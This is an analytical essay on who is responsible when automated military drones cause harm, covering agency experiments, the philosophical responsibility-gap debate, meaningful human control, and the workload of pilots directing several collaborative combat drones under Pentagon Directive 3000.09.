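Designers do face this dilemma, but the experiment makes it look a little simpler than it would be in practice. A perfectly accurate AI that leaves only one action available has effectively made the decision for the participant. Real software would sometimes offer the wrong action, and a supervisor would then help only if they noticed and could do something else. Participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

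The final crash also shows that people can feel more responsible than they are. Nobody could have prevented it, whether they had one option or six. Those with several options could not know this and felt more responsible, presumably because they thought another choice might have worked. A dishonest designer could exploit this by giving supervisors one sensible action and one absurd one, so that they accept responsibility for decisions that were never really theirs. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". Elish's moral crumple zone would then include operators who blame themselves.

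It is less clear whether people who felt less responsible held the AI more responsible. According to the abstract, judgments of the AI's and its developer's responsibility did not change between the groups. In the results section, however, judgments of the AI differed significantly between the group with one option and the group with six, while those of the developer did not change significantly. This matters for the idea of a moral buffer because designers can try to correct people's belief if they transfer responsibility to the machine, but people who simply feel that they had no choice may be right.

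### Cadets deciding whether to fire

The participants in both experiments were civilians, and nobody in the simulations was going to die. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) came closer to a military decision by asking 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to act as drone operators on a simulated battlefield. The cadets were in their third or fourth year and had studied the laws of war.

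Participants saw a grid showing groups of allied troops and sometimes one enemy. If they left the enemy alone, five allies would die. If they attacked when allies were nearby, they had a 10 to 50 per cent chance of killing 10, 20 or 30 of them. In the first condition, the computer only helped participants see how close the allies were. In the second, it also displayed the risk on a coloured scale, and in the third it recommended whether to attack.

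On a scale from −100 to 100, the cadets rated their responsibility for their decisions at 84 on average with the basic help, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. The last two figures were not significantly different. The cadets seemed to feel less responsible even when the computer only supplied information, whereas people in the parcel experiment felt less responsible only when they had no alternative. One reason may be that every cadet tried all three conditions and could compare them, while each participant in the other study experienced only one.

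The cadets' time estimates did not change with the level of help. Salatino and colleagues suggest that the two measures may reflect different mental processes. The short delays may also be a reason. They lasted no more than 0.8 seconds, and Berberian and colleagues had found no effect of automation at 0.75 seconds. The estimates suggested a weaker sense of agency in the difficult trials, where an attack might kill allies, than in the easy ones, which was the reverse of what the researchers had expected. These results make it risky to use time estimates to measure how seriously someone takes a life-and-death decision.

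The cadets also did not attack significantly more often when the computer helped them, even though they felt less responsible. They minimised expected allied deaths slightly better with the recommendation than with the risk scale. This is some evidence against the assumption that people who feel less responsible behave worse. But the cadets could work out the best answer by arithmetic, and there were no civilians on the grid. A crew looking at a blurry figure who may be a child has a much harder decision to make, and more opportunity to leave it to the software.

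Military life itself might affect the sense of agency. The review of AI and agency describes research in which both people who acted under orders and people who gave them had a weaker sense of agency. In a strike, the commander and the pilot could each feel that the other one did it. The study *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* found that officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even to help someone. The crews Chapa interviewed, however, were proud of having objected to strikes. Perhaps experience changes this, or perhaps the crews who felt differently had fewer objections to describe.

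None of these studies tested trained drone crews making lethal decisions with different amounts of automation. Campo studied crews who had made such decisions, but did not compare them by how much the software had done. The experimenters could control the software, but no participant believed that a person might really die. The results therefore can't show whether a software recommendation would make an experienced Reaper crew feel less responsible, or whether feeling less responsible would make that crew less careful.

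The Air Force could test this in its simulators by showing working crews the same ambiguous target with and without a recommendation, and sometimes making the recommendation wrong. Asking the crews how responsible they felt would be useful, but counting how often they asked for another look or refused to fire would be more important.

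## Can a drone cause harm for which no one is responsible?

When software leaves a crew with little to decide, the crew may feel less responsible for what the drone does. Some philosophers think that with enough automation the crew would be right to feel this way, and that a machine could kill someone without its operator, commander or maker deserving the blame. They call this a responsibility gap.

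### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) is about learning machines in general, including office lifts and a robot dog. Its argument starts with a rule for ordinary objects. If someone uses a candle properly and still burns the house down, that person is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. People know what a candle will normally do, which gives them control over it and therefore responsibility for it.

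Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. Matthias then adds software that films the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and steers around ground that looks like the difficult stretches. The vehicle falls into another hole, but this time the technician did not send it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound, the code was correct, and the decision depended on what the software had recorded on Mars. Nobody had enough control over that decision to be responsible for it.

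More careful programming would not solve the problem, because a machine that learns by trial and error while it works has to make some errors.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to war. In its example, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but here it is not obvious whom to charge.

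Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes being able to foresee what it might do.
2. If a machine learns in use or chooses its own targets, its makers and users lack that control over some of its actions.
3. So no person is responsible for those actions.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because nobody can punish it.
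5. In a just war, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for the people killed.
6. So it is wrong to fight with such machines.

Matthias argues that people lack control over learning machines, which he thinks society cannot realistically give up. Sparrow makes the claims about punishment and just war, and he bases them on an idea of respect. In his view, killing people without anyone being responsible for the decision treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why.

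### Where the gap would begin

None of this applies to a Reaper whose crew makes each decision. In the Uruzgan strike, identifiable people changed a report of a child to a report of an adolescent. Having many contributors to a strike makes blame hard to assign, but a responsibility gap exists only if no one can be blamed. Sparrow accepts that having a person approve every use of lethal force avoids the problem for now.

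A malfunction doesn't create a gap in responsibility either. *Lethal Military Robots* (Royakkers and Olsthoorn, 2018) mentions a robotic gun that malfunctioned in South Africa in 2007 and killed nine soldiers. Investigators can look into a fault like that in the usual way, by checking for a bad part, a bad design or poor maintenance.

People can still be responsible for harm caused by a machine that acts alone. A Reaper drone that has lost its control link still flies to waypoints that people entered. Hellström, in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* (2012), gives the example of a landmine, which is fully autonomous once somebody has laid it. But it can do only one thing, in response to one trigger, and whoever laid it knew what that was. Hellström therefore prefers to consider a machine's "autonomous power", meaning the number and complexity of the actions, interactions and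 decisions it can manage on its own. The Phalanx, a ship's gun that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles without anyone pressing a button, has more autonomous power than a landmine, but people still restrict its fire to a zone that civilians are not allowed to enter.

A drone could cause harm for which no one is responsible only if its software made a choice that nobody had made in advance or could have predicted, and if no person was in a position to catch a bad choice.

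Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer combines readings from several sensors into moving icons marked as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but has only seconds to do it and cannot check how the computer arrived at the icon. The argument that no one is responsible therefore starts to apply while a person still controls the trigger, once that person can no longer tell whether the machine is wrong.

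In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but they did not object because their captains assumed that the Vincennes, with its sophisticated Aegis defence system, had information they lacked. This was not a responsibility gap, since people had the right answer and could have spoken up, but their confidence in the machine kept them from acting as a check on it.

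Sparrow doubts that the rule requiring human approval will last. Air combat may become too fast for people, enemies can jam the link that carries the approval, and a force whose weapons must wait for permission would be at a disadvantage against one whose weapons don't have to.

### The commander who takes the risk

Sparrow rejects the comparison between a commander who sends out an autonomous drone and an artillery officer. Both know that their weapons may hit the wrong thing, and armies hold artillery officers responsible for where their shells land. But an artillery officer chooses the target and accepts some scatter around it, while an autonomous weapon chooses the target itself. The more the choice is the machine's, the less fair it is to blame the commander.

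One answer is that a commander can control the risk of harm without controlling whom the drone harms. Suppose a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack any legitimate target, and it bombs a particular truck. The commander did not control whether it would bomb that truck, but did control whether people in the region faced the risk, because there would have been no bombing without the order. Someone who shoots into a crowd blindfolded does not control who dies either, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

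Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, make a similar point using Sparrow's own analogy. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to be blamed. Simpson and Müller reply that it is clear who is responsible when child soldiers kill. When the children are those abducted and armed by the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are responsible. Giving a weapon to someone who is not competent to use it is negligent, and the negligent person is responsible for the result. The same is true of someone who hands a learner the car keys and stays at home.

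This is a good reply to a commander who deploys a machine that nobody understands and then blames it for being unpredictable.

But negligence requires a careless decision, and the commander may not have made one. Suppose the service tested the drone for years, found that it hit the wrong people less often than human crews did, and used it only in the conditions it had tested. Sending out that drone is a reasonable risk, unlike arming a child. If it then bombs a surrendering column, the commander is responsible for having taken the risk but is not to blame for the bombing, just as a surgeon who recommends a sensible operation with a one per cent chance of death is not to blame when a patient dies of it. The reply therefore closes the gap only where the commander was careless.

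### Naming someone beforehand

Another reply is to settle who is responsible before the drone takes off. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can do this, and Noorman and Johnson's account of negotiated responsibility implies something similar. Royakkers and Olsthoorn discuss a blunter proposal by the philosophers Champagne and Tonkens, under which a senior officer would sign a "blank check", accepting blame and punishment for whatever the machine does. The machine would not be used if nobody were willing to sign.

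Armed forces already do something like this. In Filler's example, the US Navy relieves a captain of command after her ship has a negligent collision, even though she was asleep in her cabin at the time. Filler concludes that any accountability gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the technology.

There are good reasons to hold the officer who approves a drone's use responsible for the harm it causes. Victims' families would have someone to question, and the officer, whose career would depend on the drone, would have good reason to ask for the test results before signing the approval.

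But people can volunteer for punishment without becoming guilty. If an innocent woman offered to serve her brother's prison sentence and the court agreed, nobody would have been punished for the crime. An officer who agreed in advance to take responsibility for a drone's actions, and then could have done nothing to prevent the killing, would be in much the same position. The case of the sleeping captain is consistent with this because, by Filler's account, the Navy removes captains for their own failure to build a crew that acts responsibly without supervision.

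It helps to separate several things that people want from responsibility. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a research report on drone swarms, sets out four gaps that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish:

- Nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- Nobody can explain the decision to others.
- Public bodies give citizens no explanation.
- Nobody was aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm in the first place.

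Naming an officer beforehand, and giving that officer the records, the training and the authority to ground the drone, can solve every problem except the lack of anyone who deserves blame. The officer would have to explain a death, and might lose a command over it, without having done anything wrong. Some people will find this unfair. It is less unfair if the officer knew the terms and could refuse them, though a general seems more likely to have that choice than a lieutenant.

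### Accidents without a culprit

Perhaps a gap in blame is nothing to worry about. Nobody was to blame for the first Mars vehicle, yet nobody thinks space agencies should stop exploring Mars for that reason.

Simpson and Müller illustrate this idea with a bridge. If someone drives a 7-ton truck over a bridge marked for 5 tons and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge was as strong as it ought to have been and a once-in-300-years flood swept it away, any resulting deaths are nobody's fault, because making the bridge stronger would have taken money from something more useful.

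Simpson and Müller think responsibility for autonomous weapons should work in the same way. Regulators set the required reliability, engineers build to it, and commanders stay within the limits of use. Each is to blame if they fail at their own part. If nobody fails and the machine still kills a civilian, nobody is to blame. They thus reject Sparrow's gap but accept a narrower one, which they call a "blameworthiness gap". Somebody might still owe compensation, as a drug company might to a patient who suffers a known side effect of a worthwhile drug.

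Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but objects to a weapon that typically makes it impossible to find anyone responsible. Hellström suggests that society could share responsibility for military robots as it does for road deaths, where people rarely hold anyone responsible for the choice of a speed limit. But most people who might die on the roads also use them, while civilians living under a foreign drone have no vote on it, and it is not there for their benefit.

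Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons to a dam built upstream of villages in a valley that sometimes floods. The dam might burst, but the villagers are better off if it is less likely to drown them than the floods were. In the same way, civilians benefit from autonomous weapons if human soldiers would have put them at greater risk. Simpson and Müller argue that the risk to civilians must be lower than it would be from an all-human force, and as low as the technology allows. A weapon that met both conditions could be permissible even if it attacked, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants.

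This is probably the best of the replies, because it specifies what an armed force would have to show before using such a weapon. Simpson and Müller call it a "deep and difficult question" whether any given weapon would pass. The comparison also assumes that the war would happen anyway. They acknowledge that machines may make it too easy to start wars, in which case the civilians might have been at peace without them.

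A good safety record also doesn't answer the relatives' question about who decided. Matthias notes that even if 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly, errors can still occur, and the figure does not settle who is responsible for them. The most that officials could tell a bereaved family is who approved the weapon, on what evidence, and why they thought the risk was worth taking, which is more than the families of many people killed in war ever hear.

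### Could the machine take the blame?

Hellström predicts that people will increasingly blame robots themselves as robots become able to do more on their own. Some already blame simpler machines. In a 1995 study by Friedman and Millett, 21 per cent of participants held a computer morally responsible for errors such as giving patients too much radiation. In a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds, people blamed a delivery robot more for its mistakes if it had decided for itself whether to continue than if it had asked a human to confirm. They also seemed to blame it less when it explained its behaviour.

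According to Hellström, people assign no blame to a remotely operated drone, because they see it as a weapon that somebody fires. They might assign some blame to a drone that received an order such as "secure that hill" and decided how to do it.

Hellström predicts what people will do, but does not think his prediction shows that they would be right. If they were right, it would be convenient for manufacturers and generals.

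Sparrow thinks that a machine can't be responsible unless people can punish it. People could stop a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow argues that these would be punishments only if the robot suffered in a way that people could pity. People would also have to feel that they owed it compensation if it later turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person. Sending it to war in place of soldiers would defeat the purpose, because its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death.

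Hellström replies that it may make sense to "punish" a robot that learns from praise and blame. Engineers already train software with rewards and penalties, but this is closer to correction than to punishment. People correct a dog for chasing sheep without thinking it is guilty, and they still expect the owner to pay for any harm to the sheep.

The ability to answer for an act seems more important than liability to punishment, which may be the wrong test of responsibility. A dying general can be responsible for a massacre that nobody will have time to punish. Software can record what it did, perhaps better than a pilot can remember it, and some software can put its reasons into words. But Filler points out that being able to reconstruct a decision is different from having someone who must answer for it. To answer for a death, someone has to recognise that it was wrong and owe something to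 the people it harmed. There is no good reason to think any present drone can do this.

Even if a future drone could be responsible for harm, the people involved would not be free of responsibility. Hellström suggests that commanders and soldiers may share it with robots, as parents do with small children.

### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask what a system must be like for someone to be responsible for the harm it causes, rather than looking for that person afterwards. They answer that the system must be under meaningful human control. This idea draws on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that people control what they do if they can recognise good reasons to act differently and follow them. Longo sets out the two conditions that apply when a machine is involved.

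**Tracking** requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people responsible for it. A drone that should stay away from civilians has to detect where they are and change course when they move or when its operators change their instructions.

Tracing requires at least one responsible person or institution to understand, or be "in a position to understand", what the system can do, its possible effects, and their own part in producing them.

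Neither condition requires a person to control the drone directly. A drone acting alone within well-understood limits could meet both, and adding a person who approves whatever appears on the screen may not help to meet either. Longo, citing work by Sterz and colleagues, lists what an effective supervisor needs: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. A supervisor without these is likely to become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over.

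The tracking condition depends heavily on what "relevant" means. A drone could respond perfectly to the wishes of a commander who wants prisoners dead, so someone has to decide whose reasons count, and people sometimes go to war over such disagreements. Tracing has a different weakness, which is that the one person who understands the system might be an engineer with no power to ground it.

### One route on the screen

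An invented case illustrates these tests. A military surveillance drone is flying home through airspace shared with civilian aircraft when a thunderstorm blocks its path. The planning software displays a single alternative route, a green line through a valley, and gives the operator thirty seconds to accept it. If the operator rejects it, the drone will circle near the storm until someone works out a route by hand. The operator accepts the route, and six minutes later the drone hits a light aircraft and kills the two people in it.

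The software had been trained to predict where traffic would be, using recordings of the positions that aircraft broadcast. This aircraft, like many small ones, did not broadcast its position. The developer had noticed the problem in testing and warned customers on page 212 of the manual to use the software only in airspace closed to other traffic. The service left the warning out of its training course. The commander later approved the software for shared airspace based on a two-page summary that did not mention the warning.

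The tracking condition clearly was not met, because the software had no information about a very important aircraft. The three usual conditions for responsibility (influence, knowledge and freedom) and the tracing condition give more complicated results.

| | Influence | Knowledge | Freedom | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes | No | Very little | No |
| Commander | Yes | Could have asked | Yes | Doubtful |
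| Developer | Yes, through others | Of the flaw, but not of the flight | Yes | Half |
| Service | Yes | Yes, but in separate offices | Yes | Yes, on a generous reading |

**Operator.** Although the operator made the last human decision before the collision, nothing on the screen suggested a danger, the training had not mentioned one, and rejecting the route meant staying near a storm. The operator might feel less responsible, as did the participants in Faas and colleagues' experiment who had only one option, and would be right to feel that way here. The operator also fails the tracing condition because they had no way to understand what the software could not detect. But if a pilot had just reported by radio from the valley, accepting the green line would have been careless.

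The two tests give different results for the commander. The commander deliberately moved the software into shared airspace, and should have asked whether anyone had tested it there. The answer was in the manual, so the commander is to blame under the usual conditions, under which being able to find out is enough. Whether the commander also passes the tracing test depends on what it takes to be "in a position to understand". If having a manual is enough, any system with a detailed enough manual is under meaningful human control. It seems better to require that someone has the training and time to understand the system before it flies. On that reading the commander fails the tracing test, and is to blame partly for letting the drone fly when nobody properly controlled it.

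**Developer.** Sparrow thinks that makers who disclose a limitation pass the responsibility to whoever deploys the machine anyway. Royakkers and Olsthoorn raise the counterargument that designers have at least a moral duty to make safe products. The developer's warning was honest and removes most of the blame, though page 212 was a poor place for it. The warning does not excuse the display, which showed a single green line when it could have shown the operator that the valley's traffic was uncertain. So the developer deserves some blame. On tracing, the developer understood the software but did not know that anyone was using it in shared airspace.

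The purchasing office had the warning and the operations staff knew where the drone was flying, so the service as a whole had everything it needed to prevent the collision. It deserves the most blame for not making one office read the other's file. Longo's version of tracing allows an institution to be the one that understands, so the service arguably met the condition. That is hard to accept, since no individual in the building knew both facts. The squad and the analyst at Sangin had the same problem. A stricter version of tracing would require a named person who knew both facts.

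There is no responsibility gap in this case, and most of the facts would have to change to create one. Suppose the developer had used radar data that included aircraft without transmitters. Suppose the service had tested the software against human planners for two years and found it safer, the operators had learned its limits, and the commander had kept within them. But the software continued to learn in service, and after a few quiet weeks it rated the valley as emptier than it was. Nobody could reasonably have foreseen that particular change.

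The usual conditions would then excuse everyone for the two deaths. The drone would still meet the tracing condition, because the commander understood that the software would keep changing and had agreed to answer for it. So a drone can meet that condition and still cause a death for which nobody deserves blame. Simpson and Müller's approach would allow this if the software was safer than human planners and nobody could have made it safer.

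An investigator would probably also ask who allowed the software to keep learning in shared airspace without anyone checking what it had learned. If that decision was careless, whoever made it is to blame.

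## Who is answerable when one person directs several drones?

The operator in the invented valley collision had thirty seconds to judge one route for one drone. The US Air Force is now buying jet drones called collaborative combat aircraft, which largely fly themselves. A fighter pilot will direct several at a time while also flying the fighter. The first two designs, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril, are in production. The Air Force wants at least 500 of the drones by 2032, according to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026).

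Two people control each Reaper, but the F-22, which will be the first fighter to direct the new drones, has only one seat. Proposals have ranged from three to eight drones per crewed fighter, so an F-22 pilot could be in charge of nine aircraft, including their own.

### What the pilot orders and what the software flies

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed an FQ-44 drone, the prototype YFQ-44A, in flight for the first time. The Air Force called the pilot an airborne "quarterback" who issued "high-level tactical directives", according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). The drone's software worked out how to carry out the directives and flew the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Crewed fighters had flown beside the FQ-44 and another type of drone that summer, but without controlling them.

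In an earlier flight, described in The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026), an F-22 pilot told an MQ-20, an older jet drone that General Atomics uses for tests, to perform tactical manoeuvres, change its waypoints, fly a patrol and carry out simulated attacks. The pilot chooses the task and the software flies the drone, much as on a Global Hawk. But a Global Hawk pilot sits at a desk and uses a mouse, whereas in a 2025 test with an MQ-20, the pilot of a single-seat jet used a tablet (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Air Force's proposed budget for fiscal year 2026 also included tablets and cables to let F-22s control the new drones, according to TWZ.

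Software can also coordinate the drones with each other. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a program called Hivemind flew several drones in formation and ran tactics for fighting aircraft too far away to see. This saves a good deal of work for the pilot, who would otherwise have to keep the drones from colliding.

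It is less clear how the pilot and the software will share the decision to fire. In July 2026, a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target, and the U.S. Air Force emphasised that it had retained "human oversight for weapon release". That could mean that a person must approve each shot before the drone fires, or that a person watches and can stop the shot. If that person is busy with another drone, the drone would not fire under the first arrangement but would under the second.

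Ground operators will have a portable control station called the Command and Control Enclave. According to Air Force Materiel Command, the Air Force finished its first evaluations of prototypes in August 2026, testing how easy they were to move and how readily companies could change the software. A ground operator would be the obvious person to monitor the drones' fuel, faults and position while the fighter pilot is fighting. The Air Force is still developing the procedures, and its Experimental Operations Unit has flown a series of sorties with the YFQ-44A in California to do so, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*.

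### Who is the drone's pilot in command?

Under the ordinary rule, each aircraft has one pilot in command, who has final authority over its flight. An F-22 pilot who orders a drone to patrol doesn't automatically become its pilot in command, just as a headquarters doesn't when it orders a Reaper to move. The ground operator could remain in command of the flight while the fighter pilot answers for the tactical orders, or command of the flight could pass to the fighter pilot along with the right to give orders.

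Either arrangement could work if everyone involved knew which one applied. Otherwise, a drone could drift towards an airliner while the fighter pilot and the ground operator each assumed the other was watching it.

Handing over several drones at once makes this harder. Trevithick reports that the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to pass control of drones to one another during a mission. Suppose an F-22 directing four drones runs low on fuel, and its pilot has to hand them to an operator on the ground. The Reaper handover described earlier took ten minutes for one aircraft. At that pace, four drones would take forty minutes, by which time the F-22 would be out of fuel. So software will have to carry out most of the handover, and the operator may accept all four drones with a tap.

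After a handover, the new operator would be in charge of four aircraft still following someone else's orders. One might be flying to a patrol area that is no longer safe, and another might have permission to attack. The Reaper that flew away in May 2017 was following an old route from its previous crew, and an old permission to attack would be worse. It would be sensible for any such permission to lapse until the new operator renews it.

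The fighter might also be shot down before anyone aboard can hand over control of its drones. The service would need to decide before take-off who takes charge of them by default.

### Seven and a half seconds

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition branch, told a conference on 1 December 2026 that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators. He was speaking about operators generally, but then said of the new drones that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". Trevithick adds that it is still unclear how many drones the Air Force expects one person to manage.

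If each drone needs one decision a minute, a pilot directing eight drones has 60 ÷ 8 = 7.5 seconds for each decision. But the pilot is also flying a fighter, perhaps in combat. If that takes half the pilot's time, 3.75 seconds are left for each decision. The pilot also needs a moment after each switch between tasks to remember what was going on. The last column below allows three seconds for that, which is a guess.

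| Drones | Seconds per decision if the pilot does nothing else | If the fighter takes half the pilot's time | After three seconds to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 7 |
| 5 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 0.75 |

In the parcel-drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants had already been watching a single drone when they were given seven seconds to choose an action. On these assumptions, a pilot with three drones would also have about seven seconds, while a pilot with eight would have little more than the time needed to tap the screen.

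Requests for decisions also won't arrive at regular intervals. Suppose that an average of eight a minute come in at random, and the pilot does nothing but deal with them one at a time. If each takes *s* seconds and the pilot is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, queueing theory gives the average wait before the pilot gets to a request as *us* ÷ [2(1 − *u*)]. At five seconds per decision, the pilot is busy 67 per cent of the time and the average wait is five seconds. At six seconds, the wait is twelve. At seven seconds, the pilot is busy 93 per cent of the time and the wait is 49 seconds.

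A pilot who spends two more seconds on each decision makes the drones wait almost ten times as long, which puts a lot of pressure on the pilot to approve requests without thinking. Real requests would probably also come in bunches, since several drones would detect the same enemy at once.

The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich called the number of robots one person can handle "fan-out". In its simplest form, fan-out is the time a robot can safely go without attention divided by the time each interaction takes, plus one. If each drone needs five seconds of attention and can then operate safely without it for 35 seconds, the fan-out is 35 ÷ 5 + 1 = 8.

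The formula for fan-out, the number of drones one operator can direct, is useful for planning, but it measures only whether the operator can attend to every drone in time. A designer can raise the fan-out by making the drones able to operate alone for longer or by getting the operator to decide faster, and both count as improvements under the formula.

Experiments suggest that operators reach a limit quite suddenly. Mary Cummings, who described the moral buffer, and Stephanie Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel for *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). The participants supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about what was going on. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops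 once a person is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. The pilot in the example above passes that point between five and six seconds per decision.

The study doesn't show that a fighter pilot can manage twelve drones, because its participants sat at a desk with two screens, had no aircraft of their own to fly, and weren't being shot at. The October 2026 test doesn't show this either, because the F-22 pilot had only one drone.

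### What happens to knowledge and control

Directing several drones weakens a pilot's influence, knowledge and freedom. A pilot with four seconds to decide can't check why the software classified a radar contact as hostile, so the pilot mostly knows only what the drone reports. A target in the air is less likely to be a civilian than a person in a village is, but the crew of the USS Vincennes still mistook an airliner for an attacker.

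The pilot's influence depends on what the drone does when the pilot fails to reply. If it holds fire, the pilot is still making the decision, and a missed request means a lost opportunity or perhaps a lost drone. If it fires unless the pilot objects in time, silence counts as approval. It seems unfair to blame a pilot much for failing to object within four seconds while handling seven other drones.

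The people who decide how many drones each pilot directs, and what a drone does when the pilot doesn't answer, usually have far more time than the pilot does and can take months to decide. If they had test results showing that pilots lose track at five drones and gave them eight anyway, they should take most of the blame for what the pilots missed.

A pilot can also be at fault for taking on too many drones. The service could give pilots the right to refuse extra drones, or to send some back to the ground operator when things get busy. A pilot who had that right but kept all eight out of pride would share the blame, whereas a pilot without it would have had very little choice.

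A human wingman looks at the target, decides whether to fire, and can face a court martial for a reckless shot. When a drone takes the wingman's place, someone else has to take on that responsibility. Defenders of having one person direct several drones can point out that a flight leader doesn't approve every turn a wingman makes, and nobody thinks that leading four jets makes the leader irresponsible. This is a good point about workload, but it doesn't show who should take on the wingman's responsibility. The quarterback comparison has the same weakness, because the other players on a football team can be blamed for their own mistakes.

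### Fewer and larger decisions

Cropsey proposes making pilots' decisions simpler. A phone is extremely complex inside, but anyone can use it, Cropsey said, and deciding "what to shoot" should be similarly intuitive. Cropsey also wants pilots to decide faster, with the warning that "speed kills, wear a seatbelt".

A simpler display would help a pilot who is overloaded with data, but somebody has to decide what to leave out. In the invented collision, the single green line was easy to understand, but it left out the fact that the software could not detect some aircraft. The more a display simplifies, the more responsibility falls on the people who designed and tested it.

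The other way to save time is to give one order to the whole group. A pilot might tell four drones to guard an area for twenty minutes and attack any hostile aircraft that enters it. The pilot then makes one decision instead of perhaps eighty, and has time to think about it properly. This makes the pilot much more like a commander who sends out a patrol, and the pilot is responsible for choosing the area, the time and the rules. But the order covers targets that haven't appeared yet, so the pilot can't judge any of them individually. Whether the order was careless depends on how well the pilot knew what the drones would treat as hostile.

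Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, thinks pilots will learn this through simulations and exercises. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," he said (quoted in Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Practice is probably the only way for a pilot to find out what a drone does with a vague order. But if the drones behave well in every exercise, pilots will also learn that they needn't check, so some exercises would have to include software errors.

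### The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule on such weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the directive, the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must leave the people who command and operate them able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

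That phrase has never had a clear definition, as noted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander may exercise the judgment earlier, by deciding where to send the weapon and what it may attack. There is good reason for this flexibility, since a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has to act faster than a drone over a town. But the directive sets no limit on the number of aircraft per person and no minimum time for a decision. Its wording alone could not refute a claim that four seconds is an appropriate level of judgment for a pilot with eight drones.

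The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. In a formation of drones, the commander authorises, the fighter pilot directs, and the ground operator may operate. All three have a duty, but the directive doesn't specify which of them answers for a particular missile.

The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and senior civilian officials must review and approve many kinds of autonomous weapon before the Pentagon develops them, and again before it puts them into service. These officials hold named posts and could reasonably be asked to explain why they thought a drone was safe to use, but they can't answer for what a pilot ordered it to do on a particular day.

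Whether a drone needs this senior review depends on whether the directive classes it as autonomous or semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, and it generally doesn't need the review. A pilot who taps three radar contacts and orders an attack has selected the targets, while one who orders a drone to clear an area of hostile aircraft has left the selection to software. A pilot who has four seconds to accept a group of targets suggested by software has formally selected them, but accepting them so quickly hardly counts as a judgment.

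The definitions came under public dispute in 2026, as the Pentagon pushed to put AI into more of its weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that they need an update rather than an overhaul, and that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The new drones show why agreement is difficult, since the same aircraft could go from semi-autonomous to autonomous within minutes if its pilot gives it a broader order. The Defense Science Board objected to levels of automation for much the same reason. A review based on aircraft type will miss such changes unless it also covers the orders that pilots may give.

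The 2023 version was still the Pentagon's rule in the summer of 2026, when senators proposed to write its review process into law.

### What the Senate committee proposed

On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which includes rules for autonomous weapons. Most of these rules came from a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The committee broadly supports such weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

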